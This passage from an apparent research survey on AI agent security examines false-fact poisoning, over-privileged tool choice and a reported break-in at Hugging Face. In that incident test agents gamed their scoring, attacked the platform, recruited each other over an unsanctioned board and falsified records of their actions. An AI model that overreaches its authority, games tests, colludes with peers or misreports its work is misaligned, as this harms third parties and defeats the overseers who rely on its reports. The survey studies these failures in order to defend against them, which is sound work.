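For all 19 models, the note on the publisher helped more than the refutation. Information about sources therefore helps against false facts, but only if it concerns their reliability. An instruction hierarchy instead ranks sources by their authority to give orders. Ana's electricity company, for example, is the best source on what she owes, even though it has no authority over her assistant.

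These results show what an agent could do with good evidence, but they don't test how easily it could find that evidence. The refutations and notes were written in advance, and Schlichtkrull reports that the best fact-checking systems judge only 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. All 60 documents were false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

Fact-checking cannot help when the planted facts are true. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to name the official winner of the Oscar for Best Picture. The agent finds a document that truthfully names the film announced by mistake, and gives that film as its answer. The researchers rewrote benchmark questions so that the answers changed, then added truthful documents about the rewritten questions to the agents' search results. Across 12 combinations of model and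 benchmark, accuracy on the original questions fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The largest drop was from 69.3% to 52.0%.

The effect was not always harmful. On one benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case it used the planted fact as a clue. GPT-5 mini gave the planted answer 20.7% of the time, and an instruction to check what each piece of evidence supported lowered that to 14.3%. Zhang and colleagues inserted the documents directly into the search results, so they did not test whether an attacker could get a page to rank highly enough for an agent to find it.

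Sellers have a reason to exploit these weaknesses. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) measures how providers' descriptions of their own tools affect which tool an agent chooses. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), cues such as a prestigious affiliation reduced models' accuracy in a paper-review task by up to 32.5%. An affiliation can be true and contain no command, so removing instructions from outside text would not remove it.

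Data labels offer some protection, but only for the actions an agent takes. For example, CaMeL can block a payment to a false account number, but it cannot show Ana which supplier's advertised price is false.

### More authority than the task needs

An agent can also overreach without any outside influence. When Li and Zhao argue that the problem goes deeper than bad defences, they rely on *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary requests on which both of them worked. It tests whether models choose the narrowest skills and tools that will do a job. Each skill *s* has a privilege level ℓ(*s*) from 0, for looking at information, to 4, for bulk or administrative control. If Γ(*q*) is the set of skills that can handle request *q*, the correct choice is:

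*s*\* = the skill in Γ(*q*) with the lowest ℓ(*s*)

For Ana's request to find one invoice, a skill that searches a folder would be correct, while one that manages the whole mailbox would be over-privileged. One set of 600 requests tests which skill the model chooses. Another set of 1,543 gives the model the right skill, with its written limits, and tests which tools it chooses. The requests cover email, online shopping and files. The models never see the privilege levels.

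Claude Opus 4.7 made exactly the right choice in 54.8% of the skill tests and 26.1% of the tool tests. Multiplying the two gives 14.3%, the best result among ten models. GPT-5.4 had the worst, at 6.4%. These products are the basis for Li and Zhao's statement that agents used the least authority needed on under 15% of requests.

That figure exaggerates the overreach. No model handled the same request from start to finish, and an exact match also fails when the model chooses too few tools, as Opus 4.7 did in about 26% of the tool tests. If we count only excess authority or a missing answer as failure, the same multiplication gives Opus 4.7 a success rate of about 34%. The tool test also counts any tool outside the reference set as over-privileged, even a harmless one. Even after these corrections, the best model would still overreach on most requests.

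Li and Zhao attribute the drift to convenience. A narrow tool may require a folder and a file name, while a broad one requires neither, so the broad tool is easier to call. Li and colleagues built this difference into the benchmark. When a request made the broader tool more convenient, models failed 75.0–97.8% of the time, compared with 4.5–50.9% on plain requests. This supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of convenience, because the two groups contained different requests. Models also failed 71.1–96.0% of the time on requests close to the limits of the assigned skill.

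Another possible cause is that nobody told the models how powerful each tool was. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested this on eight models in 544 scenarios. Adding each tool's privilege to its description reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while adding irrelevant details in the same format did not help, but most models still moved to a more powerful tool after trying the standard ones. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found over-privileged choices across a wide range of models in simulations where a weaker tool would have been enough.

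Neither the source of the request nor the result reveals this kind of failure, so a defence has to compare the authority the agent used with the authority the task required. Even then, a reviewing model can miss it, as auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to the agents' own efforts to pass the test and describes no outside attacker prompting it. Some agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to fool the scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

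Messages between agents made the attack much larger. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents assigned work to others or pressed them to risk their own tasks for the group. These messages fit the definition of prompt injection, because the agents were doing what peers with no authority over them wanted. A rule that agents have no authority over one another might have limited the recruitment, but it would not have stopped the agents that started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board.

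The agents' judgement did not stop them either. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers. A model can therefore predict harm correctly, or know the limits of its authority, and still act. Limits outside the model can work without its cooperation, but here the isolation between agents had also failed. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had run. All the examples were small, but such records could mislead a reviewer that relied on them.

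### What each approach can detect

The entries below assume that source labels are correct, that a harm check has access to the relevant facts, and that someone has recorded what the user authorised. The evidence after each verdict shows how far real systems have met those conditions.

| Attack or failure | Source-based | Consequence-based | Authority-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction, obvious harm | Yes. All 629 AgentDojo attacks failed against CaMeL. | Yes. GPT-5.4 never obeyed a README instruction to delete the account file. | Yes. AttriGuard stopped AgentDojo's fixed attacks on both models tested. |
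| Injected instruction, plausible wrong answer | Yes, but training is unreliable. Meta-SecAlign failed in 36.7% of document cases. | Only if the error looks harmful. Opus 5 failed in 19.2% of incorrect cases and 4.1% of harmful ones. | Only if the request settles the detail. Attackers beat AttriGuard by suggesting a relevant website. |
| Preference planted in memory | Yes, if the label stays with the memory. Maloyan and Namiot proved a similar guarantee for their gate. | Rarely. A reviewer flagged 11.4% of the skills that SkillX made from harmful records. | Possibly, if the user must approve new memories. None of these studies tested this. |
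| False or misapplied facts | Not by tracing instructions. Notes on publishers' reliability cut Opus 4's errors from 65.0% to 6.7%. | Only with the missing facts. Refutations cut Opus 4's errors to 33.3%. | Not if the action fits the request. RANDORI paid a fake bill in two runs. |
| Harmless steps that add up to harm | Not if the user sends them, as in the 253 split tasks. | Only across the whole sequence. Guard models passed about 97% of single steps. | Only if the limits cover the combined result. Showing people that result cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 24%. |
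| Jailbreak by an authorised user | Only if a higher-ranking rule forbids the act. With such a rule, IH-Challenge training cut unsafe responses from 6.6% to 0.7%. | Yes. Testers found one serious weakness in Anthropic's latest classifier in 198,000 attempts. | Not by comparing the act with the request, because the user asked for it. |
| Excess authority with no attacker | No. The over-privilege tests contained no outside instruction. | Not if the result is the same. Those tests allowed narrow and broad routes to one result. | Yes. Stating the limits cut reviewers' misses from 67–92% to 8–26%. |
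| Agents starting or joining an attack | Recruitment only. Some Hugging Face attackers began cheating before they found the board. | Yes, but detection may not prevent it. The agents knew the attack was unethical. | Yes, but the limits need enforcing. The agents knew the attack was outside their task. |
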